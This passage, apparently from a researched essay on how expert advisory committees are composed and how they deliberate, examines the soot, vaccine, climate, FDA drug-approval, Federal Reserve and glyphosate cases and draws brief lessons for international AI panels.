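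Tony Cox, CASAC's new chairman, was a risk analyst whose clients had included the American Petroleum Institute. Even so, in April 2019 his committee told Wheeler that it lacked the necessary expertise and asked him to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one. Wheeler instead appointed a dozen consultants to answer the members' written questions. The lung doctors' professional society complained in *EPA Issues Final Particulate Matter Standard* (2020) that these consultants had "significant industry connections".

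Twenty of the dismissed scientists met anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists hosted them for two days in October 2019 to review the same documents as CASAC. They wanted an annual limit of 8 to 10 micrograms and a daily limit of 25 to 30. Reilly (2019) reported in *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help* that they doubted EPA's leaders would listen but thought judges might.

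CASAC met two weeks later. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams' *Particulate Matter (PM) Standards* (2019), by 13 November it had drafted a letter advising EPA to keep every limit, although the agency's staff had proposed lowering the annual one. In the final letter that December, the members agreed on the daily limit but not on the annual one. Most wanted to keep the annual limit at 12. A minority, including the lung specialist Mark Frampton, thought recent studies finding harm below 12 put that limit in doubt. In December 2020 the agency announced in *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020) that it was keeping both limits.

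The panels had read the same studies but disagreed about what would count as proof. Most of this research compares death rates in cleaner and dirtier places, after adjusting for factors such as income and smoking. Cox argued that such comparisons cannot show that cutting pollution would cut deaths, and wanted methods that test cause and effect more directly. The independent panel followed EPA's usual practice of weighing these studies together with laboratory experiments on people and animals, and found the case convincing. EPA's staff had estimated that a limit of 12 still allowed about 45,000 deaths a year and that a limit of 9 would prevent about 12,000 of them. A member who shares Cox's view of proof can set that estimate aside. An official who appoints several such members therefore does much to determine the panel's advice without telling anyone what to conclude.

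### The next two changes

In March 2021 Michael Regan, the new head of EPA, dismissed every member of CASAC. He said the previous administration had sidelined science and that he wanted to restore trust in the agency's advice. The seven members he named in June included only two from the old committee, one of them Frampton. The new chair, the biostatistician Lianne Sheppard, had served on the disbanded panel and had joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in suing over the ban on grant holders. Cox and another dismissed adviser then sued, arguing that the new committees were unbalanced because they had no members from industry, but lost the case.

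In March 2022 the new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high but disagreed about the right figure. EPA chose 9 in February 2024. It did not change the daily limit, although most of the committee had advised lowering it.

| Who | Date | Annual limit | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel | October 2019 | 8–10 | 25–30 |
| CASAC under Cox | December 2019 | Most: 12. Minority: lower | 35 |
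| EPA decision | December 2020 | 12 | 35 |
| CASAC under Sheppard | March 2022 | Most: 8–10. Minority: 10–11 | Most: 25–30. Minority: 35 |
| EPA decision | February 2024 | 9 | 35 |

*Micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air.*

The next administration dismissed the whole committee in January 2025. That November, EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the limit of 9, arguing that the agency had adopted it without the full review the law requires.

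### Which soot panel was right?

The two panels in 2019 had the same documents and the same question, and they met two weeks apart, so neither the evidence nor the mandate can explain why their advice differed. Membership probably explains most of the difference. CASAC was also smaller and short of specialists, but that too resulted from how its members were selected. The 2022 advice is weaker evidence that membership matters, because the second committee had newer studies, though the independent panel had reached the same range without them.

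There are also reasons to doubt the independent panel's neutrality. EPA had picked its members under President Obama, and its host was campaigning for tighter rules. The panel's chairman, Christopher Frey, took a senior post at EPA in 2021. The comparison is between experts chosen by two different administrations, and it cannot show which group gave better advice.

Evidence from outside both panels makes it very likely that the independent panel was right that 12 micrograms was too high. The Health Effects Institute, which is funded by both EPA and the car industry, paid for large studies in the United States, Canada and Europe that found death rates rise with fine particles even below 12 micrograms. In 2020 researchers at Harvard analysed the records of 68.5 million older Americans, partly with methods designed to separate cause from coincidence, as Cox had wanted. They estimated that a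 reduction of 10 micrograms would lower the risk of death by 6 or 7 percent. In 2021 WHO cut its guideline from 10 to 5. Some doubt will remain because nobody can randomly assign people to decades of dirty air, and the case for 8 over 10 or 11 is less clear.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends how US doctors should use vaccines, and its advice carries more force than CASAC's. Once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine free of charge. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children program covers.

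Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members on 9 June 2025. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that conflicts of interest plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for any vaccine. His department added that without the dismissals the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. The charge about conflicts was out of date, since researchers at the University of Southern California found that the share of members reporting a conflict fell from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. The committee also did not support every vaccine. In 1999 it withdrew its recommendation of a rotavirus vaccine that had caused bowel obstructions in some babies.

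In June 2025 the new members voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, although about 96 percent of American flu doses contained none and many studies had found no link between thimerosal and autism. In September they voted unanimously to leave the decision on Covid-19 vaccination to patients and their doctors, whereas the old committee had voted 11 to 0 in June 2024 to recommend the updated vaccine for everyone over six months old. In December they voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, which the committee had done since 1991. If the mother had tested negative for the virus, parents would decide with a doctor.

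The Covid-19 vote is weak evidence about the new members. Most of the old committee's own working group had favoured a narrower recommendation in April 2025, and Britain was already offering the vaccine only to older and more vulnerable people. The hepatitis B vote is much stronger evidence. No earlier committee had made a similar change, and acute infections in American children had fallen by about 99 percent since the early 1990s. The new majority argued that a baby whose mother tests negative faces little early risk, and Denmark does not vaccinate such babies at birth. But American hospitals fail to identify some infected mothers, babies can catch the virus from other relatives, and about 90 percent of those infected at birth stay infected for life. On the available evidence, the new advice was probably worse than the advice it replaced.

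Kennedy also removed the medical societies, which he called special interest groups, from the working groups that assess the evidence and draft the recommendations. Before the thimerosal vote, CDC staff posted a review that found no link with autism, which the agency then took off its website. So the new votes reflect changes in who prepared the evidence as well as in who voted.

### What the court could do about ACIP

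The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 Judge Murphy ruled that they were likely to win. He found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 current members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Several of the others were distinguished in other fields, such as emergency medicine, psychiatry and transplant surgery. Murphy reasoned that a committee of non-experts cannot represent a fair balance of experts' views. He also objected to the speed of the selection. Finding new members used to take about two years and involve an open call for candidates, but Kennedy announced his first appointments two days after the dismissals. The judge blocked 13 of the appointees and suspended the committee's votes on thimerosal, Covid-19 and hepatitis B. He also suspended the government's January 2026 decision, made without consulting ACIP,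 to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

The appointees' lack of relevant experience was enough, so he did not need to decide whether Kennedy had chosen them for their opinions. A health secretary who used an open call to find sceptics with strong publication records in vaccine research would be much harder to stop. CASAC under Cox is closer to that situation.

Another difficulty is that the Act covers advice, while ACIP's recommendations have legal effects. In *Scheduling Order* (2026), the judge asked the parties whether the Act still applied, since the Supreme Court had said that a similar health panel stopped being an advisory committee once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. Both sides agreed that it did. If the Act had not applied, ACIP might have had weaker membership rules than committees with less power over patients.

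Critics of the ruling have some good arguments. Jaffe (2026), a lawyer on the opposing side, complains in *We've asked the First Circuit to unfreeze federal vaccine policy* that the opinion never defines the criteria for balance that new appointees would have to meet. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, the government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), accuse a single judge of having "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". They appealed only against the block on the 13 members. At the hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court seemed to share part of their concern. He said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*.

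The committee had not met since the ruling. Rochelle Walensky, a former director of the CDC, told a conference of infectious disease doctors that this had left several questions unanswered, including whether to give babies an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, but one of their leaders called this a "Band-Aid" and said they lacked the resources to replace a working committee. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), whose publisher is one of the plaintiffs, reports both remarks. In June 2026 a new charter narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines, and the health department is taking nominations for new members until the end of December.

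### Five authors on the climate

In 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, commissioned a new report on greenhouse gases and the American climate without having to dismiss anyone. He asked John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to write it. All five were known for arguing that the standard assessments overstate the danger. Wright said he had chosen them for their rigour and honesty, wanted a more open debate, and had no control over their conclusions.

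He may well have been telling the truth about that, since he had little need to control conclusions he could predict from the authors' earlier work. They wrote that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The department published the report on 29 July 2025. On the same day, EPA cited it in a proposal to revoke the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which is the legal basis for many climate rules.

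The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that Congress chartered to advise the government, began its own review in August and paid for it. Its committee reported in September that the 2009 finding was accurate, that the evidence had since grown stronger, and that the harm to Americans was beyond scientific dispute.

This comparison is looser than the one on soot. Wright's group set out to highlight evidence it thought others had neglected, while the Academies asked whether the 2009 finding still held, so part of the difference between their reports comes from the questions they addressed. The Academies also tend to recruit from the scientific mainstream and would rarely pick a group like Wright's. The Act has separate rules for the Academies, including a requirement to publish the names of proposed members so that the public can object.

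Again, checking the content gives better evidence of quality. More than 85 climate scientists reviewed the energy department's report and published a long list of errors in September 2025. Some researchers cited in the report, including Zeke Hausfather and Benjamin Santer, said it misrepresented their work. These complaints count for more than the number of scientists on each side, because anyone can easily check them by comparing the cited paper with the report's claim.

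The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025, arguing that Wright had set up an unbalanced committee in secret. He dissolved the group three weeks later, and the department then told the court that there was nothing left to decide. Judge William Young disagreed and ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the Act. In February EPA revoked the 2009 finding anyway, mainly on legal grounds, so the report may have made little difference. But the ruling came six months after the report was published. Even if EPA had relied on the report's science, the Act's requirements for balance and open meetings would have been enforced too late to affect what the five authors wrote.

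## Committees whose votes can be counted: drug approval and interest rates

CASAC reviews the soot limits only once every few years, and Wright's climate group wrote a single report. When a committee gives so little advice, a bad result could come from its design or from bad luck. American committees on drug approval and interest rates have made hundreds of comparable decisions, so researchers can look for patterns in their votes.

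The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls in outside experts when it finds a drug hard to judge. They meet in public, usually for a day, and vote on the agency's questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. FDA staff write the questions, and both the agency and the drug's maker supply briefing papers. The vote does not bind the FDA, which makes the decision.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its votes are binding, so it is not an advisory body, but it is useful here because researchers can compare how its members argued when they thought nobody outside would read their words with how they argued once they knew outsiders would.

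### Financial ties and votes

Many of the doctors who know a disease best have also worked for companies that make drugs for it. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviews the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 through 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one voting expert disclosed a financial tie, most often consulting fees or investments, but the FDA rarely excluded anyone.

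They then analysed votes on specific drugs, which was possible for 76 meetings. An expert with a tie to any affected company was 1.1 times as likely to vote for the drug as a colleague without one. For example, if 60 percent of experts without ties voted yes, 66 percent of those with ties would. The 1.1 figure is based on only 23 meetings, because unanimous votes and meetings where nobody has a tie give no information about the difference. Removing the votes of everyone with a tie made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but did not change the result of any vote.

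Both sides found support in this finding. In the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the economist John Calfee, of the business-oriented American Enterprise Institute, concluded that most leading doctors put their reputations ahead of their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues had already argued that no court would tolerate that much bias in a jury. They also wrote that each person with a tie made the meeting 10 percent likelier to favour the drug, which was an overstatement because the ratio describes individual votes. But ties can occasionally decide a result. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which their sample did not cover, 93 percent of the votes from experts who had taken consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, against 56 percent of the other votes. Without the paid consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off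 the market.

Experts with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the drug, although a competitor would presumably prefer to see it rejected. Ties to the drug's own maker made no measurable difference, but only 11 meetings were available to test that.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) had far more data: 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This was enough to separate members with ties only to the maker from members with ties to both the maker and its competitors. Each result is an odds ratio, which is a group's odds of voting yes (the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote) divided by the odds for members without ties. The last column below converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that 60 percent of members without ties vote yes.

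| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Maker only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Maker and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the maker only | 4.97 | 88% |

A member who works for several companies probably depends less on any one of them, and a vote that helps one may hurt another. That would explain the first two rows. The third is harder to interpret, because companies are likely to offer board seats to doctors who already think well of their products. Some of those members would have voted yes anyway, so the ratio probably overstates the seat's effect.

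Later work hasn't settled how much ties matter. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between ties and yes votes using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote yes. Members' expertise explained their votes better than either measure. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, describes the evidence on members as mixed. The evidence on members of the public who address the committees is much clearer. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a company had flown a speaker to the meeting.

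Excluding experts with financial ties can leave a committee without knowledge it needs. One FDA meeting on whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart had no cardiologist in the room, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou studied the transcripts of 563 meetings and found that discussions covered more ground when members' declared interests added up to more money, probably because companies hire people who know a lot. Lurie and colleagues counter that 7 of the 16 drug committees kept the share of members with ties at or below 20 percent, so a determined agency can find experts without them. The evidence supports excluding members who work only for the drug's maker much more strongly than it supports banning every tie.

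The FDA has become stricter about conflicts of interest, at least on some committees. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that the FDA invited about 29 members to each of 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025. It excluded members 15 times and issued only one waiver for a financial conflict. In April 2025 the head of the FDA also announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed, though those on the opioid committees had no vote.

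### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until August 2007, members of FDA drug advisory committees voted aloud in turn. The chair picked who went first, and each member explained their vote before the next one spoke. The FDA worried that later voters were following earlier ones, so it had everyone vote at the same moment by pressing a button and explain their votes afterwards.

Following earlier votes can be sensible for each member but bad for the committee. Suppose members vote in turn, and each member's own reading of the data has a 70 percent chance of being right. The first two vote no, and the third leans towards yes. The third has two readings for no and one for yes, so should vote no. The fourth realises that the third would have voted no either way, learns nothing from that vote, and faces the same choice. A committee of 12 can reach a unanimous no this way based on only two members'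 readings.

About 45 percent of committee votes were unanimous before the change to simultaneous voting, and about 26 percent were afterwards. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate how often members followed earlier voters. In its model, some members vote only on their private assessment of the drug, while others also take the earlier votes into account. Nobody can follow anyone when all vote at once, so the simultaneous votes helped show how members vote on their own assessments. The paper estimated that about half of members were willing to vote against their own assessment if the earlier votes pointed the other way. But members who were willing to follow often agreed with the earlier voters anyway, so only about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn went against the member's own assessment, or roughly one vote per question on a committee of 13.

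Chan and Markou think this account leaves out the most important part, the discussion before the vote. Members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons can stay quiet during the debate, but if everyone votes at once, they have to ask their colleagues beforehand. The transcripts fit this explanation. After 2007, a larger share of questions went to other members by name (9.9 percent, up from 8.0), quieter members spoke more, and the discussions covered more subjects. Chan and Markou measured the range of subjects with a program that places words with similar meanings close together and calculates how widely a meeting's words are spread. In their statistical model, broader discussion accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes.

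Drugs approved under the new rule were also less likely to have problems later. Of the 70 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved under the old rule, 6 later left the market over safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 under the new rule. Among drugs that the FDA had approved without a boxed warning, the strongest kind it requires on a label, the share that later needed one fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. Committees recommended 67 percent of drugs before the change and 72 percent after it, so the improvement did not come from turning more drugs away.

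This is encouraging but not conclusive. Every committee switched on the same day, so there are no unchanged committees for comparison, and conflict-of-interest rules were tightening in the same years. Safety problems have also had less time to appear in newer drugs. After Chan and Markou adjusted for that, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically clear.

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, studied a panel on heart devices where seating determined speaking order. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that later members follow earlier ones, because the study covered only votes with a minority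 and so left out the unanimous votes, where following would be most common.

### How often the FDA follows the advice

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) covers 376 meetings with votes from 2008 through 2015. The FDA acted against the committee's advice 22 percent of the time. In three quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than its advisers, for example by refusing a drug they had endorsed. The FDA was more likely to go against the advice when the committee was divided. Neither members' conflicts of interest nor press coverage was associated with whether the agency followed the advice.

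*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) seems to show the opposite, but most of the contradiction disappears when the two studies use the same follow-up period. Daval and colleagues covered 2010 to 2021, and by November 2022 the FDA had acted against the advice in only 12 percent of cases. Among new drugs, 20 of the 25 disagreements were approvals that the committee had opposed. Zhang and colleagues stopped counting one year after the vote, and Daval and colleagues also give figures for that point.

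| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

*The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced.*

After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved 8 that they opposed, so the FDA was again the stricter of the two in about three quarters of the disagreements. Over the following years it approved most of the drugs it had held back, along with some that the advisers had rejected. Approvals after a negative vote typically came about two years later, often perhaps because the company had produced better evidence, and it would be unfair to count such cases as overruling the committee. The FDA could have asked the committee to review the new evidence, but it held a second vote on only eight drugs.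 The committee had rejected six of them the first time and supported all eight the second time.

An agency may follow 88 percent of the advice it gets without being influenced by it. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may simply be predicting what the agency will do, or that the agency may arrange the meeting to favour the answer it wants. The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Its vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the FDA authorised that dose without consulting them again, a decision that would not appear in any count of votes followed or ignored.

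The wording of a question may also affect how advisers vote. The FDA asked advisers whether it should delay approval of two cancer drugs until trial results arrived. They said yes, but the agency approved both drugs before the results came in. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA phrased the same kind of question in very different ways, and they recommend research on how the phrasing affects votes.

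Chan and Markou report that the FDA follows 97 percent of unanimous recommendations and 82 percent of those backed by a majority. Much of the gap must come from unanimous cases being easier. But if some of it reflects the persuasive power of unanimity, the 2007 change improved the committees' advice while making it slightly easier for the FDA to ignore.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Federal Reserve staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the central bank to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts after five years, and members expected their future words to be published too. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress he feared that publication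 would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The change was close to an experiment, because it surprised the members and had nothing to do with how they had been debating. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used it to test whether publicity discourages disagreement. They reasoned that a member who worries about reputation will be reluctant to be the only one on record with a mistaken view. Formal votes on the committee are nearly always unanimous or close to it, so they searched the transcripts for disagreement voiced in discussion. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman.

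A simple before-and-after comparison doesn't account for changes in the economy. Members may have disagreed less in the mid-1990s because there was less to disagree about. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings, so anything that affected everybody, such as the state of the economy, cancels out. Newer members should respond more to publicity, because outsiders have not yet made up their minds about them.

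The researchers used a program that groups words into topics based on which words tend to occur together, then calculated the share of each member's remarks that went to each topic. They analyzed the two main parts of a meeting separately. In the first, members present their views of the economy, which they have had weeks to prepare. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond.

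After 1993 newer members cited more figures and covered more topics in the first part than experienced members did, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the second part they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent. So publication seems to have improved preparation and increased conformity among the same people. The average member also spoke 30 percent more words in the policy discussion but asked 29 percent fewer questions, as one would expect of people reading from prepared remarks. Editing may account for part of this change, since staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

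Meade and Stasavage's result also looks less general because Hansen and colleagues, who estimated dissent from the topics members raised, found no clear change in the average member.

To weigh the benefit of better preparation against the harm of conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how much other members, and Greenspan in particular, went on to discuss the topics that member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, and they conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. That is plausible, but a colleague can take up a topic without learning anything from it, and Hansen and colleagues did not test whether the committee set better interest rates.

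The number of formal dissents suggests that something besides transcripts affected members' behavior. The FOMC has seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Calomiris (2020) reports that between 1957 and 2013 the governors dissented 208 times and the presidents 241 times, but only 4 of the governors' dissents came after 1993, a fall from about 5.5 a year to one every five years. The presidents' dissents fell much less, from about 4.6 a year to 3.6, although publication exposed them just as much. Calomiris's explanation is that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. This is easier for the governors, who work in the same buildings as the chairman. One former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each of them in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

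*How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) finds that the Fed's final decision follows the chair's preference almost one for one and responds only weakly to anyone else's.

### Panels that write reports

Most international panels on AI write reports instead of voting, so none of these percentages applies to them directly. The finding about voting order probably carries over best. In the example of the 12 experts who disagree about a disaster, the secretariat could have them discuss the evidence and then write down their estimates before anyone announces a number. This would take almost no extra effort, but Chan and Markou warn that the benefit may be smaller in private meetings with little at stake.

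The findings on financial ties are less reassuring for a report than for a vote. One biased vote in 13 seldom changes a result, but one biased author can leave a study out of a chapter, and colleagues from other fields may not notice. Ties to several companies also seem unlikely to cancel out in AI as they appear to in medicine, because rival drug makers often want opposite answers about a particular drug, while rival AI developers may all want light regulation. This matters for bodies such as the UN panel on AI, where some members' interests are in dispute.

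The Federal Reserve's experience applies most closely to experts whose careers depend on how they look in the record. FOMC members also knew that readers would see who had said what. The British government published SAGE's minutes late, and they usually left out who had argued what, so SAGE's members had less reason to conform and less to gain from being seen to have prepared well. A secretariat that publishes arguments without names may avoid some of the conformity, but it would probably lose some of the extra preparation too.

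## Glyphosate: two bodies, two questions, two answers

The wording of a question may sway the FDA's advisers, but its effect is clearer in the case of glyphosate, a weedkiller that two expert bodies assessed within eight months of each other. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, found it unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people. The contradiction mattered to farmers, regulators and courts because glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world and the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup.

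### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm in some circumstances. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is, given how much of the hazard people encounter.

IARC assesses only hazards. Its groups reflect how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes, which is why processed meat is in the same group as tobacco. In its public answers on glyphosate, IARC (2015) said that the chance of developing cancer depends on factors such as exposure and the strength of the effect.

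EFSA had to advise the European Commission on whether farmers should keep using glyphosate, so it also needed to estimate safe doses. It set the acceptable daily intake at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) calculated that long-term intake from food in Europe was about 0.6 percent of that limit. They worked at EFSA and the German institute that drafted its assessment, so they were defending their own work.

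IARC and EFSA both assessed whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard. EFSA used a classification scheme whose definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence match IARC's, and it decided that glyphosate did not belong in any cancer category. Many commentators were therefore too generous in concluding that both bodies were right. Fox News' *Mixed message on weed killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty*, for example, reported specialists saying that one had assessed hazard and the other risk.

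A better example of an answer compatible with IARC's came in 2016 from a joint panel of WHO and the UN's food agency. The panel could not rule out that very high doses of glyphosate cause cancer in mice, but it thought glyphosate in food was unlikely to give people cancer.

### What each body looked at

| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
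| Evidence | Public studies, including public summaries of company studies | Public studies and the companies' full reports |
| Experts | 17 named experts from 11 countries | EFSA staff and experts nominated by EU governments |
| First draft | The experts | A German government institute |

Farmers spray products that mix glyphosate with other ingredients, some of which are much more toxic to cells. EFSA (2015) said that the distinction between glyphosate and these products mainly explained why the two bodies weighed the data differently. IARC's director, Wild (2016), asked EFSA to delete that sentence. He had a good case, because IARC based its finding of sufficient evidence in animals on studies of pure glyphosate. The distinction matters more for DNA damage, where several studies found effects from the products but not from glyphosate itself. EFSA left the assessment of the products to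 national governments. Manufacturers don't disclose their full ingredients, so independent researchers cannot work out which ingredient causes the damage.

The rules on evidence probably mattered more. Companies had paid for nearly all the usable cancer studies in rats and mice. IARC knew these studies mainly through reports published by EPA in 1993 and by a WHO panel in 2004. EFSA had the full study reports, plus five newer studies it considered valid. IARC declined to use some company data in online supplements to published articles because the tables lacked enough detail for independent assessment.

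Each way of choosing experts had a possible bias. EU governments had already licensed glyphosate products, so the experts they nominated might have been reluctant to find them dangerous. IARC excludes people with vested interests, but a programme that exists to identify cancer hazards may attract scientists who worry about them. The record doesn't show that either system is consistently stricter. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both systems had classified, and about half of the classifications matched. The EU was stricter on 14 of the others and IARC on 11, although most of those 11 came from IARC's recent reviews.

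### The same mice, read two ways

Two company studies were central to IARC's finding on animals. The counts below are for male mice.

| Tumour and year of study | No glyphosate | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tumours, 1983 | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Blood vessel cancers, 1993 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

*The high dose was 4,841 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in the 1983 study and 1,000 in the 1993 study.*

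A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the undosed group. For the kidney tumours, a difference as large as 3 in 50 against 1 in 49 would occur about 32 percent of the time even if glyphosate did nothing. A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. In the usual version, the kidney tumour trend has about a 3 percent probability of arising by chance, below the customary cut-off of 5 percent. For the blood vessel cancers, the probability is about 6 percent on the pairwise test, just above the cut-off, and well below the cut-off on the trend test.

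IARC had the better argument about which test to use. It relied on trend tests. EFSA gave them less weight, partly because the companies had planned pairwise comparisons before the studies began, and an analyst who chooses a test afterwards can pick whichever one gives a significant result. In *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, Portier, Armstrong and colleagues replied that trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours and that the EU's own guidance recommends them. The report of a later workshop, *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, points out that EPA's guidelines treat a significant result on either test as enough to rule out chance.

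But a statistically significant result doesn't prove that glyphosate caused the tumours, and EFSA had other reasons for doubt. More of the high-dose mice in the 1983 study survived to the end, which gave them more time to develop tumours. They also received nearly five times the recommended maximum dose, which damaged the liver and bladder, and damaged tissue can develop tumours as it regrows. The objection about dose doesn't apply to the 1993 study, because the EU's assessment found no harmful effects at its top dose. For that study, EFSA argued that the number of cancers was within the range the laboratory normally saw in undosed mice. It could also have pointed out that the 1983 mice on the much higher dose had none of these cancers.

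The studies that only EFSA used did not resolve the disagreement. Portier and colleagues thought they added support for IARC's conclusion, including significant trends for kidney tumours in two more mouse studies. EFSA rejected one of the two because a virus had infected the animals. In the other, the only two kidney tumours occurred at a dose above 4,000 milligrams. Tarazona and colleagues accept that two of the four valid mouse studies show a significant trend for kidney tumours, but think the results overall are too inconsistent to reflect a real effect.

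With this many studies, false alarms arising by chance are a serious problem. If scientists check ten types of tumour in both sexes across 12 studies, they run 240 tests, and about 12 would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level even if the chemical were harmless. Requiring a significant result on both kinds of test reduces these false alarms but misses more real carcinogens. IARC's purpose is to give an early warning, so it has more reason to tolerate false alarms than a regulator whose finding leads to labels and restrictions. The workshop concluded that the difference between hazard and risk mandates was not a main reason for the disagreement, but a body's purpose can still influence how much proof its members want.

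### The same farmers, read two ways

The bodies agreed even more closely on which human studies to use, but still reached different conclusions. The Agricultural Health Study followed American farmers and pesticide applicators. Non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, developed in 71 of 41,035 glyphosate users and 21 of 13,280 non-users. The rate was about 1.1 times as high among users, a difference that could easily be chance. In a pooled analysis of smaller studies, 36 of 650 lymphoma patients had used glyphosate, compared with 61 of 1,933 healthy people. Before any adjustment, the patients' odds of having used it were about 1.8 times as high.

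IARC thought the farmers' study had not followed people for long enough, and Portier and colleagues noted that it had only 92 lymphoma cases, while the pooled analysis had 650. EFSA's *Specific responses to the open letter sent by Prof. Christopher Portier* replied that 71 of those 92 people had used glyphosate, compared with only 36 of the 650. It added that the review IARC relied on had linked lymphoma to 9 of 14 groups of pesticides. Farmers use many chemicals, so some of those links may reflect the effects of other pesticides.

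IARC called the human evidence "limited", while most of the EU's experts called it "very limited". The difference mattered because "limited" evidence could have supported classifying glyphosate as a suspected carcinogen. Experts from one EU country wanted that classification, and EFSA published their minority view.

### Accusations from both sides

In November 2015 Christopher Portier, a former US government scientist, and 95 others wrote to the EU's health commissioner to object to EFSA's assessment. In a later commentary, Portier and colleagues complained that outsiders could not check the assessment because it relied on confidential data. The German report also named no authors, and nearly all its references were blacked out. EFSA replied that its summaries of the company studies were at least as detailed as those IARC had relied on. EFSA's director described IARC's work as a "first screening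 assessment", and Wild demanded corrections before he would confirm a planned meeting between the two agencies.

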